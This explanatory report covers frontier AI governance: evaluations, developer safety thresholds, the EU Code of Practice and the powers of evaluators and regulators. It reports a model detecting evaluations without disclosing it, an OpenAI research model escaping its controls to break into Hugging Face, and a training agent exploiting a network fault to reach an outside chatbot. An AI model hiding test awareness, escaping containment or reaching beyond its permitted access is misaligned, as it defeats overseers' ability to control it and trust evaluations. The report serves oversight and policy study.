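# Who sets the standards, runs the evaluations and grants early access to frontier AI models

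## The decisions behind a model release

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. It can write software, answer scientific questions and work through long tasks on a computer, but some of these abilities could also help a person break into a network or make a weapon. The developer, the company that trains the model and controls access to it, therefore tests for dangerous abilities before release. Governments and private testing organisations sometimes test the model as well. The results inform separate decisions about whether to release the model, what safeguards to apply and who may use it first. The people who ran the tests do not make all of these decisions.

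### Models, tests and thresholds

A rule for frontier models applies only to models that meet its definition, so whoever writes the definition partly decides which models get tested. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science with advisers from over 30 countries and international bodies, uses "frontier" loosely for particularly capable general-purpose AI. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines a frontier model more strictly, as one no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing models. US Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), considers only cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency sets a classified threshold, and a model above it becomes a "covered frontier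 model".

An evaluation is a planned test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's testing body, described the main kinds in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before the institute took its present name in February 2025. Automated question sets are the cheapest. Agent tests give the model software tools and a task that takes many steps, such as finding a "flag" that the testers have hidden in a target computer. Uplift studies compare people who have the model with people who have only existing tools, such as internet search.

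Red teaming is testing in which people or programs try to make a model or its safeguards fail. UK AISI's experts either follow a set scenario, such as the steps of a particular crime, or start from an open goal, such as making a lot of money, and see how far the model gets. In AISI's sketch of testing tiers, an automated round took one to two weeks, including checks and a report, while full expert red teaming could take several weeks. A fixed release date can therefore rule out the deeper tests before there are any results.

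A standard is a written rule on what to test, how to test it and what result is acceptable. It may cover only part of this. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) gives the example of NIST AI 800-2, a document on automated benchmark tests from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. A threshold is the result at which a rule requires action, such as stronger safeguards or a delay. Developers can set their own thresholds in a safety framework, a published policy that also sets out what the company will do when a model reaches one. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025.

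### Who runs the tests

Developers usually assess their own models, and most rules accept this. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) records self-assessment in 90 of 136 provisions. Thirty allow assessment by an independent third party, and some instruments offer a choice between the two.

A third-party evaluator is any organisation other than the developer that tests a model or checks the developer's claims. It may be private or part of a government. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also puts contractors in a separate "second-party" category. This distinction is useful because a tester can be outside the company and still work for it.

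Each kind of tester has a different weakness. The developer knows the model best but is judging a product it wants to sell, and Brundage and colleagues point to pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early. Outside testers are more sceptical but generally have less access, and a developer that shares non-public information with them can influence the timing, scope and publication of their work. Government testers can draw on secret intelligence about threats, which matters for weapons and hacking, but Brundage and colleagues say they struggle to hire specialists and keep pace with the industry. Brundage and colleagues conclude that private auditors should do most of the checking under public oversight, though several of them work for organisations that assess AI companies.

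An audit is broader than an evaluation. The auditor uses non-public information to check a developer's claims and practices against a standard, and may examine security, records and internal decisions as well as the model. The auditor should therefore notice if a company's safety process is poor, even if its model passes every test.

### Measuring the danger and deciding what follows

Whether a test measures the danger is a technical question, and often it does so only in part. Multiple-choice tests let a model reach correct answers by shortcuts, as Bengio and colleagues note, and good benchmark scores do not reliably predict behaviour in real use. *Safety Under Scaffolding* found that measured safety can differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points depending on the test's format. Uplift studies come closer to measuring what a model adds to what a person could already do, but the survey of twenty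 jurisdictions found them in only two of the documents it covered.

A red team that finds nothing leaves a particular puzzle, and *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) supplies the arithmetic. Let q₁ be the chance that one round of testing draws out a dangerous ability from a model that has it, and q₀ the chance that a round registers the ability in a model that lacks it. After n independent rounds with no success, the odds that the model has the ability change by this factor:

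[(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]ⁿ

If a test never reports an ability that the model lacks (q₀ = 0) and each round has a one-in-two chance of detecting an ability that it has (q₁ = 1/2), five rounds that find nothing cut the odds that the model has the ability to about a thirtieth of what they were. If q₁ is one in twenty, the same five rounds leave the odds at more than three quarters of what they were. To estimate q₁, testers have to try their method on a reference model that they know has the ability, and the paper finds that almost none report the resulting rate. Someone who reads "no dangerous behaviour found" therefore usually cannot tell which case applies.

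The governance question is who decides whether a test counts, whether its result is good enough and whether the model can be released. Better measurement can inform these decisions but doesn't determine who should make them. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) compares three ways of testing for hacking ability. HonestCyberEval is a light test that gives the model strong guidance, so failure is informative because the model could not do the task even with help, while success is only a weak sign of risk. BountyBench is closer to real operations but takes much more work to set up. CyberGym can give more precise results but needs more computing power. A regulator might start with the light test and require a heavier one if warning signs appear. But how much burden a given gain in confidence justifies is partly a value judgement, as the paper accepts, and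 somebody needs the authority to make it. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues knew of no established mechanism for validating, before release, a developer's decision to accept a risk.

Test results are also harder to interpret when models suspect they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, by the think tank IAPS, cites UK AISI's testing of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, in which the model correctly identified evaluations 80 percent of the time and disclosed this in only 2.3 percent of interactions. A reassuring score may therefore reflect how the model behaves in general or only how it behaves when tested. Deciding which takes judgement, so it matters who interprets the score.

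### One release, step by step

In this invented example, a company called Larkfield plans to release a model, Heron, on 1 June. Larkfield has a set of 100 hacking tasks. Its safety framework requires it to build stronger safeguards before releasing a model that solves at least 50% of them. Heron solves 40%, and Larkfield announces that the model is below the threshold.

Larkfield's own security team chose the tasks. Heron might have scored 60% on an easier set or 20% on a harder one without being any more or less dangerous. A government tester who knew about real attacks might have picked tasks that nobody at Larkfield would think of.

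Larkfield's managers set the 50% threshold a year earlier, after discussing what a criminal group could do with such a model. Evidence can help them choose a threshold, but the choice also depends on how much risk the company will accept, and most of the people who would bear that risk work elsewhere. Larkfield wrote the framework and can rewrite it. If the managers may raise the threshold to 60% after seeing a score of 55%, they have to follow it only when they want to.

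Larkfield's engineers ran the test with a limit of 2 million tokens for each task. Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and their number is a common measure of its computing effort. The engineers counted an attempt as a failure if it reached the limit.

Somebody then reruns the test with 20 million tokens per task, and Heron, unchanged, solves 55%. This jump is invented, but real models also score higher when they can use more tokens. In UK AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the allowance from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved results on software engineering tasks by about 25%. No model completed one simulated network attack, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, until the testers allowed at least 30 million tokens. AISI treats a score that is still rising when the test stops as a lower bound. Larkfield's 40% was accurate for a short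 test, but it was a poor basis for saying that Heron was under the line.

Larkfield could have rerun the test at any time. An outside evaluator could have done so with enough model access, computing power and time before 1 June, though how much of these outsiders get varies a good deal. Nobody else could have rerun it, because they had no access to Heron.

Larkfield's safety team and executives saw the full result, including the 2 million token limit, while the public saw only one sentence. An outsider who does not know about the limit has no reason to ask for a rerun with a higher one. Brundage and colleagues observe that public information rarely gives the precise conditions of an evaluation.

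Larkfield's chief executive had the power to delay the release. An evaluator could have advised waiting, and a government could have asked for a delay, but a government would have needed legal authority to compel one. Executive Order 14409 states that its section on frontier models does not authorise any mandatory licence or clearance before release.

Larkfield gave twelve organisations early access to Heron, two weeks before its general release. It picked large banks and software companies so that they could find and repair weaknesses in their own systems before attackers had the same tool. That is a sensible use of early access, but it also gives those twelve a head start over everyone else, and a regional hospital with old software may need the two weeks more than a bank does. If Heron's real score is 55%, early access is worth more than Larkfield's announcement suggested.

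### Control over the test

Larkfield chose the tasks and owned everything the test ran on. An organization can have one of these kinds of control without the other. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), a study of African and international testing, calls them design authority and infrastructure authority.

Design authority is the power to decide what to test, how to score it and how to read the results. Its larger form, framework authority, is the power to set the rules for what counts as harm, which measures and scoring tools to use, and how to analyse the results. Its smaller form, content authority, is the power to contribute tasks, data or languages under rules that someone else has written. A hospital group that supplied ten of Larkfield's hundred tasks would have content authority but no say over the 50% figure.

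Infrastructure authority is control of the model access, computing power, data and money that a test depends on. Adan and colleagues say an evaluator has this authority if it controls these resources for the funded period and no provider can withdraw them at will. By this standard, a charitable grant counts as the evaluator's own resource, while free computing credits from a provider give the evaluator partial authority at best.

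In a variation of the example, an outside evaluator, Quill, writes the hundred tasks and the scoring rules, so it has design authority. But Larkfield grants the access to Heron, pays for the computing and can end both, and it has paid for 2 million tokens per task. Even if Quill's staff are sure that a longer test would give a higher score, they cannot run one.

In another arrangement, a government laboratory holds a secure copy of Heron and has its own computers and budget, while Larkfield's tasks and rules stay the same. The laboratory has infrastructure authority but not design authority. It can run the longer test and get 55%, but it can't change Larkfield's rules. If only scores at 2 million tokens count under those rules, the official result is still 40%.

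A body with both kinds of authority still controls only the test. Quill could own its tasks and computers, be guaranteed a copy of the model, and publish the 55%, and Heron could still be released on 1 June. Acting on a result requires a separate power, which belongs to whoever can hold back the model.

| Actor | Decisions it can take |
|---|---|
| Developers | Which tests to run and with how much effort; their own thresholds; which outsiders and early users get the model; when to release it, within the law |
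| Governments | Which models a rule covers and what it demands; whether to test models themselves, where they have access; whether to block or delay a release, where the law gives them that power |
| Standards bodies | What to recommend as a sound method or an acceptable result; a developer, buyer or lawmaker then decides whether to adopt it |
| Private evaluators | Whether to accept a developer's terms; what to test within the access they get; how to interpret the results and, if their contract allows, what to publish |
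| Early users | Whether to take part; which of their own systems to check and repair first; what to report back to the developer |

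## Thresholds that developers set for themselves

Larkfield set its threshold at 50% of a set of hacking tasks, but real safety frameworks rarely use numerical thresholds. Most of their thresholds describe in words what a model could help someone do, and people at the company decide whether the evidence fits the description. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework all work this way. The companies adopted them voluntarily, although lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union later built on such frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI.

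### From a named danger to a release

OpenAI's handling of its model Astra in 2026 shows the usual sequence. The company first names a capability that could cause severe harm, in this case hacking, and defines levels of it. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not release a model that reaches the "High" level until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI has no plans to release it. For hacking, a model is Critical if, with the right tools, it can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

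The next step is to test the model and interpret the results. In August 2026 OpenAI warned that Astra might reach Critical, and it ran more evaluations. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, reported that the company now believed Astra met the threshold, the first of its models to do so. That judgement meant stronger safeguards were required. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, recommends which safeguards a release needs, and OpenAI's top management approves or rejects the recommendation.

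No score alone determines whether a model has crossed one of these thresholds. Anthropic's 2023 policy came closer to a fixed test by specifying evaluations in advance, but in October 2024 the company replaced them with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. It explained that fixed tests could miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) goes further, stating that the company cannot yet give specific details in advance about which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. The reasons are sound, but as a result outsiders can't know before a test what result would count as crossing a threshold.

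Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Under the September 2025 version of its framework, the company runs early-warning tests meant to raise an alert before a model reaches a level. A model that has reached one needs a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable. An internal governance body must find the safety case adequate before the model's general release.

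The response required when a model crosses a threshold also differs. One of Anthropic's thresholds covers models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use biological or chemical weapons capable of catastrophic damage. For these models, the company relies on protections it already has in place, including classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers), access controls and rewards for outsiders who find ways past the safeguards. A higher threshold covers models that could replace one of the few hundred or so specialists whom a well-funded team would need to design a new weapon. For those models, Anthropic plans to apply protections that are at least as strong to a wider range of uses, and to advise policymakers.

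Alongside these plans, Anthropic publishes more demanding recommendations for the whole industry. At the higher biological threshold, they would require a developer to make a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers could not reliably defeat its safeguards or steal the model. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Crossing a threshold therefore triggers planned measures at Anthropic but does not generally bar a release.

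### Automated AI research in three frameworks

All three companies have a threshold for AI that does AI research, because faster research could bring every other danger forward.

| Framework | Threshold for automated AI research |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five; or the company observes or expects a doubling of the pace of AI progress, plausibly owing in large part to automation, with still more acceleration likely |
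| OpenAI, April 2025 | High: as useful as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, measured against 2024. Critical: a superhuman research agent, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Use of AI has made progress substantially faster than historical rates; or a model can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at comparable cost |

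A laboratory that made two years' worth of progress in one, mostly because AI did the work, would probably meet Anthropic's threshold. It would be well short of the fivefold pace in OpenAI's Critical threshold, though it may have passed OpenAI's High threshold long before. Google DeepMind's threshold is "substantially" faster progress, so someone would have to decide whether double the pace qualifies.

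The baselines differ too. OpenAI measures progress against 2024, which is a fixed baseline. Anthropic uses two baselines, and progress must be double both. The first is the fastest pace it has sustained over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI. The second is the pace it would expect today without such help, which it can only estimate because it can't observe how fast it would progress without AI.

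Anthropic's doubling threshold is also harder to reach than it sounds, because progress compounds. In the company's illustration, computing power and the efficiency of methods each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain overall. Doubling the pace means fitting two such years of progress into one, which is an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

### Who judges, who can overrule and who can rewrite

At Anthropic, staff experts write a risk report every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about development and release. They pass their decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects most of the board. The policy gives the board and the Trust a veto only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that Anthropic's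 models add little to risks that other developers already create.

The same two people propose changes to the policy. The board approves them after consulting the Trust, and Anthropic must publish the new text on or before the day it takes effect, so the public may get no advance notice. The Responsible Scaling Officer also decides how to interpret unclear wording in the policy. There are some checks on their authority. At least 200 employees receive the full risk reports, and staff can report breaches anonymously. Since April 2026, the Trust has also been able to demand an outside review, and the reviewers have needed its approval.

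The founders' voting power limits what the Trust can do. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the company's October 2026 filing for investors to mean that the founders will largely run Anthropic indefinitely through a special "Class F" share. On this reading, the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, which would run the company only once enough founders had left. Mowshowitz describes the Trust as a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, is a co-founder, so one of the two people who judge whether a threshold has been met belongs to the group that largely controls the company.

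OpenAI separates advice from decisions more clearly. Its Safety Advisory Group oversees the framework and makes recommendations, including on changes to the text. Management can reject them, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees what management does. The April 2025 version sets no notice period for amendments. It also lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, as long as OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change and keeps its own protections stronger than the rival's. By August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* covers its duties under Californian and European law.

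Google DeepMind also keeps the decision in-house. Under the February 2025 version of its framework, bodies such as councils at Google DeepMind and Google would approve the response once a model triggered an alert. The company has committed to reviewing the framework regularly and can change it without anyone else's consent.

### OpenAI's staged reviews

A framework built around a model's release can miss incidents that happen before it. In July 2026, an OpenAI research model that the company never meant to release got past its controls during an internal hacking test and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, is partly a response to that incident. It divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment.

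OpenAI requires a model and its safeguards to pass a safety review before each move to the next stage, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). During research, OpenAI relies on isolation and monitoring because it does not yet trust a model's training to prevent harm. Before employees can use the model in their daily work, where it may reach the internet, internal messages and source code, OpenAI tests how it behaves and how easily people can monitor it. Before public release, the company runs more safety tests and publishes the results, and outsiders also test its most capable models. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the release.

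The reviews remain internal. The Safety Advisory Group may examine a decision at any stage but is not required to. The board committee oversees the process.

OpenAI also wants to apply safety cases to training itself. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026), it argued that developers should need structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from repeated attempts and feedback. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because new abilities appear at each level, which makes the rigour of aviation or nuclear power hard to match. At the time, OpenAI had some initial guidelines and was still working on the framework that would turn them into rules.

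An incident eight days earlier shows why a capability threshold would not have been enough. During training, an OpenAI agent found a fault in the network settings and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but two and a half hours passed before staff stopped the job. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. A better estimate of the model's hacking ability would not have fixed the weak containment or the slow response.

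### Anthropic's declaration of 10 November 2026

As Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public in the autumn of 2026, its filings for investors described its threshold for automated research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compared the versions. On 2 November Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it wrote that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of ...", not on what it had observed from current models. It also removed a line saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

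The day before the declaration, Anthropic published test results for its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, in which it judged that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". This is compatible with the declaration, which was about the pace of the company's research as a whole. The policy treats that pace as a separate way to meet the same threshold.

That route depends on the words "observe or expect". In an invented example, a company tracks capability with an index. It estimates that the index would rise 10 points a year without help from AI, and the fastest sustained rise it has seen without such help was 11 points. The threshold is therefore 22 points a year, twice that record. The index rose 18 points this year, and the company forecasts a rise of 23 next year, so it is below the threshold on what it observes but above it on what it expects. If its analysts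 had put the earlier record at 12 points, the threshold would be 24 and the forecast would fall short too.

The policy does not specify the index, the time horizon of the forecast or how confident the company must be in it. The company must also judge whether it is "plausible" that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and whether the trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration. Zinner points out that the filing did not name the future models or give the size or date of the expected acceleration. Readers could learn that Anthropic had met its threshold but could not check the reasoning.

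Allowing forecasts makes sense because a benchmark trend shows acceleration only after the research behind it is finished. Anthropic admitted in its filing of 2 November that it had in the past recognised a significant acceleration only afterwards. Its August risk report had put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. The evaluator METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), thought it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold in July. A rule that required observed results would have been slower still. In November the loose wording let Anthropic declare early, but it would also have let more reluctant managers decide that their forecast was too uncertain to count.

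The declaration obliged Anthropic to do less than a reader might expect. At this threshold the company plans to do ambitious security research, log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for trouble, test its models' behaviour systematically, and write risk reports that outsiders review. It had already finished one item, a goal it set itself and judged that it had met. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October, ahead of a January 2027 target, the company completed an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards, which it had compared with the findings of paid outside testers.

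It is less clear whether outside review is required. The policy's detailed section requires it when a heavily redacted risk report covers a model that crosses the threshold, but the declaration named no model. Two days after the filing, Zinner found no separate announcement on Anthropic's news or policy pages. The company told investors that it was still "evaluating the implications".

None of the planned measures on the list requires a pause, but on 30 November Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic had paused general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. Amodei had announced the pause in an essay that day.

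### When the line moved

Anthropic keeps a public log of amendments, which makes its changes easier to trace than those of its rivals. In October 2024 it admitted that it had completed its latest evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. It said the delay had allowed better testing, and it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. It also disclosed that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it make several attempts and keeping the best. The missing techniques are more serious than the minor delay because leaving them out can make a model look weaker than it is, though Anthropic judged the risk to be low.

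In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard. Of the attackers it might have to protect against, the standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. It now excluded all sophisticated insiders, as well as any insider under a state's control. Anthropic reasoned that the main biological danger came from large numbers of people getting past a model's safeguards, so the few employees able to steal a model hardly changed the risk. The argument is reasonable in itself, but the change took effect eight days before Anthropic first applied the standard to a model, Claude Opus 4. That timing makes it hard to tell whether Anthropic narrowed the standard for the reason it gave or to make it easier to meet.

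The largest change came on 24 February 2026, when Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy replaced a public commitment with company plans, public goals and recommendations for the industry. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had still committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. It still promises to delay in narrower cases, such as when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

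Two weeks before that rewrite, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed the old threshold for automated research, and that doing so took more subjective judgement than it would like. The timing doesn't prove that Anthropic changed its policy because its models were nearing the threshold. Anthropic had also published a report on the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 even though it judged that the model had not crossed the threshold. Still, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic changed the rule because it had stopped making sense or because it had become inconvenient.

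Further versions followed in April, May and July. Some tightened the policy, for example by giving the Trust its say over outside reviews. The July version narrowed the research threshold so that rapid but steady progress would no longer count, even if AI made it dramatically faster. Anthropic explained that the threshold should capture the start of runaway self-improvement and conceded that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". The July version also reduced the audience for the full risk report from all staff with regular clearance to a group of at least 200. Anthropic cited the sensitivity of the material and its own growth.

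Other developers have had similar cases. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models, compared with months for earlier models. OpenAI said automated tests had made the work more efficient. Google opened its Gemini 2.5 Pro model to users in March 2025 and published the safety documentation about three weeks later. It explained that the first release was experimental. If a company can call a widely available model experimental, it can delay a safety report without changing its framework.

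### Leaving the judgement to developers

The argument for letting developers set their own thresholds is that they know more and can act faster. Anthropic's staff can see internal research data that no outsider could assemble alone, and they found lapses in their own tests that the public would probably never have noticed. OpenAI moved from a warning about Astra to a formal designation in two weeks. A legislature could hardly have redrafted the research threshold three times between February and July 2026 as problems with the wording emerged. Some of those revisions made the rule clearer.

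Commercial interests, however, discourage strict thresholds, especially for automated research. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as saying that using AI to improve AI is the core of its business plan, and that the company will lose to its rivals without it. On that reading, Anthropic would be setting a danger threshold for an ability that it tells investors it must have. OpenAI's managers face a similar conflict whenever their advisory group recommends a safeguard that would delay a product.

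Defenders reply that nobody should have taken the frameworks for unbreakable promises. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post that accompanied Anthropic's rewrite, notes that the company could always revise its commitments and had warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar ones. That is accurate and weakens the charge of bad faith, but it also concedes the critics' main point. If a developer can rewrite a threshold when it matters, the threshold restrains the developer only as far as publicity, employees and its own directors deter it from doing so.

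Safety practices also vary between companies. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* gave Anthropic the highest overall grade, partly because its safety framework was comparatively well established, and gave xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failing grades. Anthropic concludes in its own policy that third parties should probably govern all relevant developers, deciding which must argue that their systems are safe and whether their arguments are good enough.

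## Standards set by law and by standards bodies

Governments have begun to write their own rules for testing AI models, and these rules vary widely in how much they leave to the developer. The European Union prescribes how a developer must assess risk but lets the developer choose how much risk to accept. California and New York mainly require developers to publish their own rules and follow them. China sets numerical pass marks for the content of a chatbot's answers, but not for dangerous abilities.

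### The European duties and the Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act sets special duties for "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", which are, broadly, models at least as capable as the most advanced ones. The Act presumes a model is in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps).

*Article 55*, as published by the Future of Life Institute, requires developers to evaluate such models, including by adversarial testing, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. Evaluations must follow "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", but the article does not name any protocols or give a score at which a model becomes too dangerous to sell.

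A harmonised standard could eventually supply the missing detail. European standards bodies write these standards at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and a developer who follows one is legally presumed to comply with the duties it covers. Until one is published, Article 55 lets developers rely on a code of practice. The Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has a safety and security chapter for this purpose.

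The Commission appointed independent experts from industry, universities and policy work to lead the drafting. Yoshua Bengio, who also leads the *International AI Safety Report*, chaired one of the working groups. In a statement printed with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs said they produced several drafts over nine months, with comments from developers, civil society and other experts. They assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow the chapter. They also warned that the 10²⁵ threshold could cover hundreds of models within a few years, and asked the Commission to update it.

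Signing the code is voluntary. In April 2026 the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 28 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety chapter. Meta was not on the list, and neither were Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. A company that does not sign must still comply with Article 55 and show the Commission that it does so by other adequate means, which involves more paperwork and less certainty that the Commission will accept its approach.

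### Who decides that a risk is acceptable

The Code requires every signatory to examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, build scenarios for each one, test the model and estimate how likely and severe the harm would be.

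The developer then writes its own acceptance criteria. For each of the four named risks, it defines tiers based on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above the model's current level. The developer explains why staying within its criteria keeps the risk acceptable and adds a safety margin for errors in testing or safeguards that fail. If the risk does not meet these criteria, the developer must not go ahead until it has reduced the risk and assessed it again.

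This is stricter than a voluntary framework in one respect, because a signatory can't declare a risk too high and release the model anyway. But the Commission has not said what level of risk is too high. Two companies could set different thresholds for hacking risk, and both could comply if they justified them well enough.

Larkfield, the invented developer from the first section, could therefore keep its threshold of 50% of hacking tasks if it could defend the figure. Its limit of 2 million tokens per task would be harder to defend, because the Code requires testers to draw out a model's abilities at least as well as the likely attackers could, and it mentions adjusting computing effort as one way to do so. Larkfield would also have to describe its method to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs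 from each relevant evaluation. Officials would therefore learn about the token limit, which Larkfield left out of its public announcement.

A developer must have its framework in place two weeks before it puts a model on the market, but it doesn't have to send the AI Office its full report on the model until the release. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the full report can come up to 15 business days later, provided that the company sends an interim report without delay, with its reasons for proceeding. The AI Office does not have to approve these documents before the release.

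The AI Office gets the full text of signatories' frameworks and model reports, apart from anything that national security law requires the company to redact. Signatories publish summaries of these documents only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove sensitive commercial information.

### When an outsider must test the model

The Code's default is that qualified independent evaluators test the model as well as the developer's own staff. They need expertise in the risk concerned, experience of testing models and suitable information security. The developer must give them adequate access, information, time and computing power, and the Code considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. (Proposals to define "adequate" access more exactly belong with the working conditions of outside evaluators.)

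The first of two exceptions covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one with respect to a particular risk. It applies only if the developer foresees no materially different way for the harm to happen, the new model scores no higher than the old one on relevant lightweight benchmarks (apart from minor differences that do not matter for the risk), and no other known change would materially increase the risk.

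The older model must also qualify as a safe reference. It can qualify if it went through the full assessment, with a report to the AI Office, or if it was on the market before the Code was published on 10 July 2025. In both cases the developer must know enough about the model and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. This exception makes sense for a smaller or cheaper version of a model that outsiders have already tested. It should rarely apply to a model that is plainly more capable than its predecessors. Its weakness is that some older models qualify as references without ever having had the Code's full assessment.

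The second exception applies when a developer looks for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. The developer must start looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and must promptly notify any evaluators it identifies. If no suitable evaluator takes the job, the developer can still release the model, but it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

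An exception like this is hard to avoid, because few organisations can test whether a model could help with biological weapons, and a shortage of them should not halt every release. But it lets the developer decide whether its own search has found a suitable evaluator. A company that offered evaluators poor terms might receive no suitable applications. It would have to justify the missing evaluation in its report, and the AI Office could challenge the explanation, but probably after the model was on sale.

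### The AI Office's powers over a model

During the first year of the Article 55 duties, the AI Office received information from developers and held technical discussions with them. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, from the European Commission, calls technical discussions "a first tool of choice" and reserves the formal powers for cases where discussions are not enough.

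One of those powers is to test a model, which the AI Office can do under *Article 92* of the EU's AI Act. It can test when the information a developer has provided is not enough to judge whether the developer has complied, or when it is investigating a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Act's panel of scientific experts. The Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing.

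The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the details. It entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission may demand access to a model's source code, its weights (the numbers the model learned in training) and the infrastructure that hosts it. This access can match or exceed that of the developer's own employees. The Commission can specify how fast the model must run and can make the developer switch off logging so that the company can't watch the test. When choosing experts, the Commission considers shared ownership, staff and resources, as well as any contract with a developer in at least the previous 12 months. The developer can object to an expert but has no veto.

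On paper, the Commission's powers go far beyond what Larkfield offered anyone. The Commission can decide what to test and compel the developer to provide much of what the tests depend on, so it can have a large share of both design authority and infrastructure authority. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* ranks the AI Office's powers among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over frontier AI.

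If an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern, the European Commission can request measures to reduce the risk. *Article 93* of the Act also lets it request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. In urgent cases, the implementing regulation allows interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before formal proceedings open. For these measures, there must be initial evidence that the developer has broken the Act and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects.

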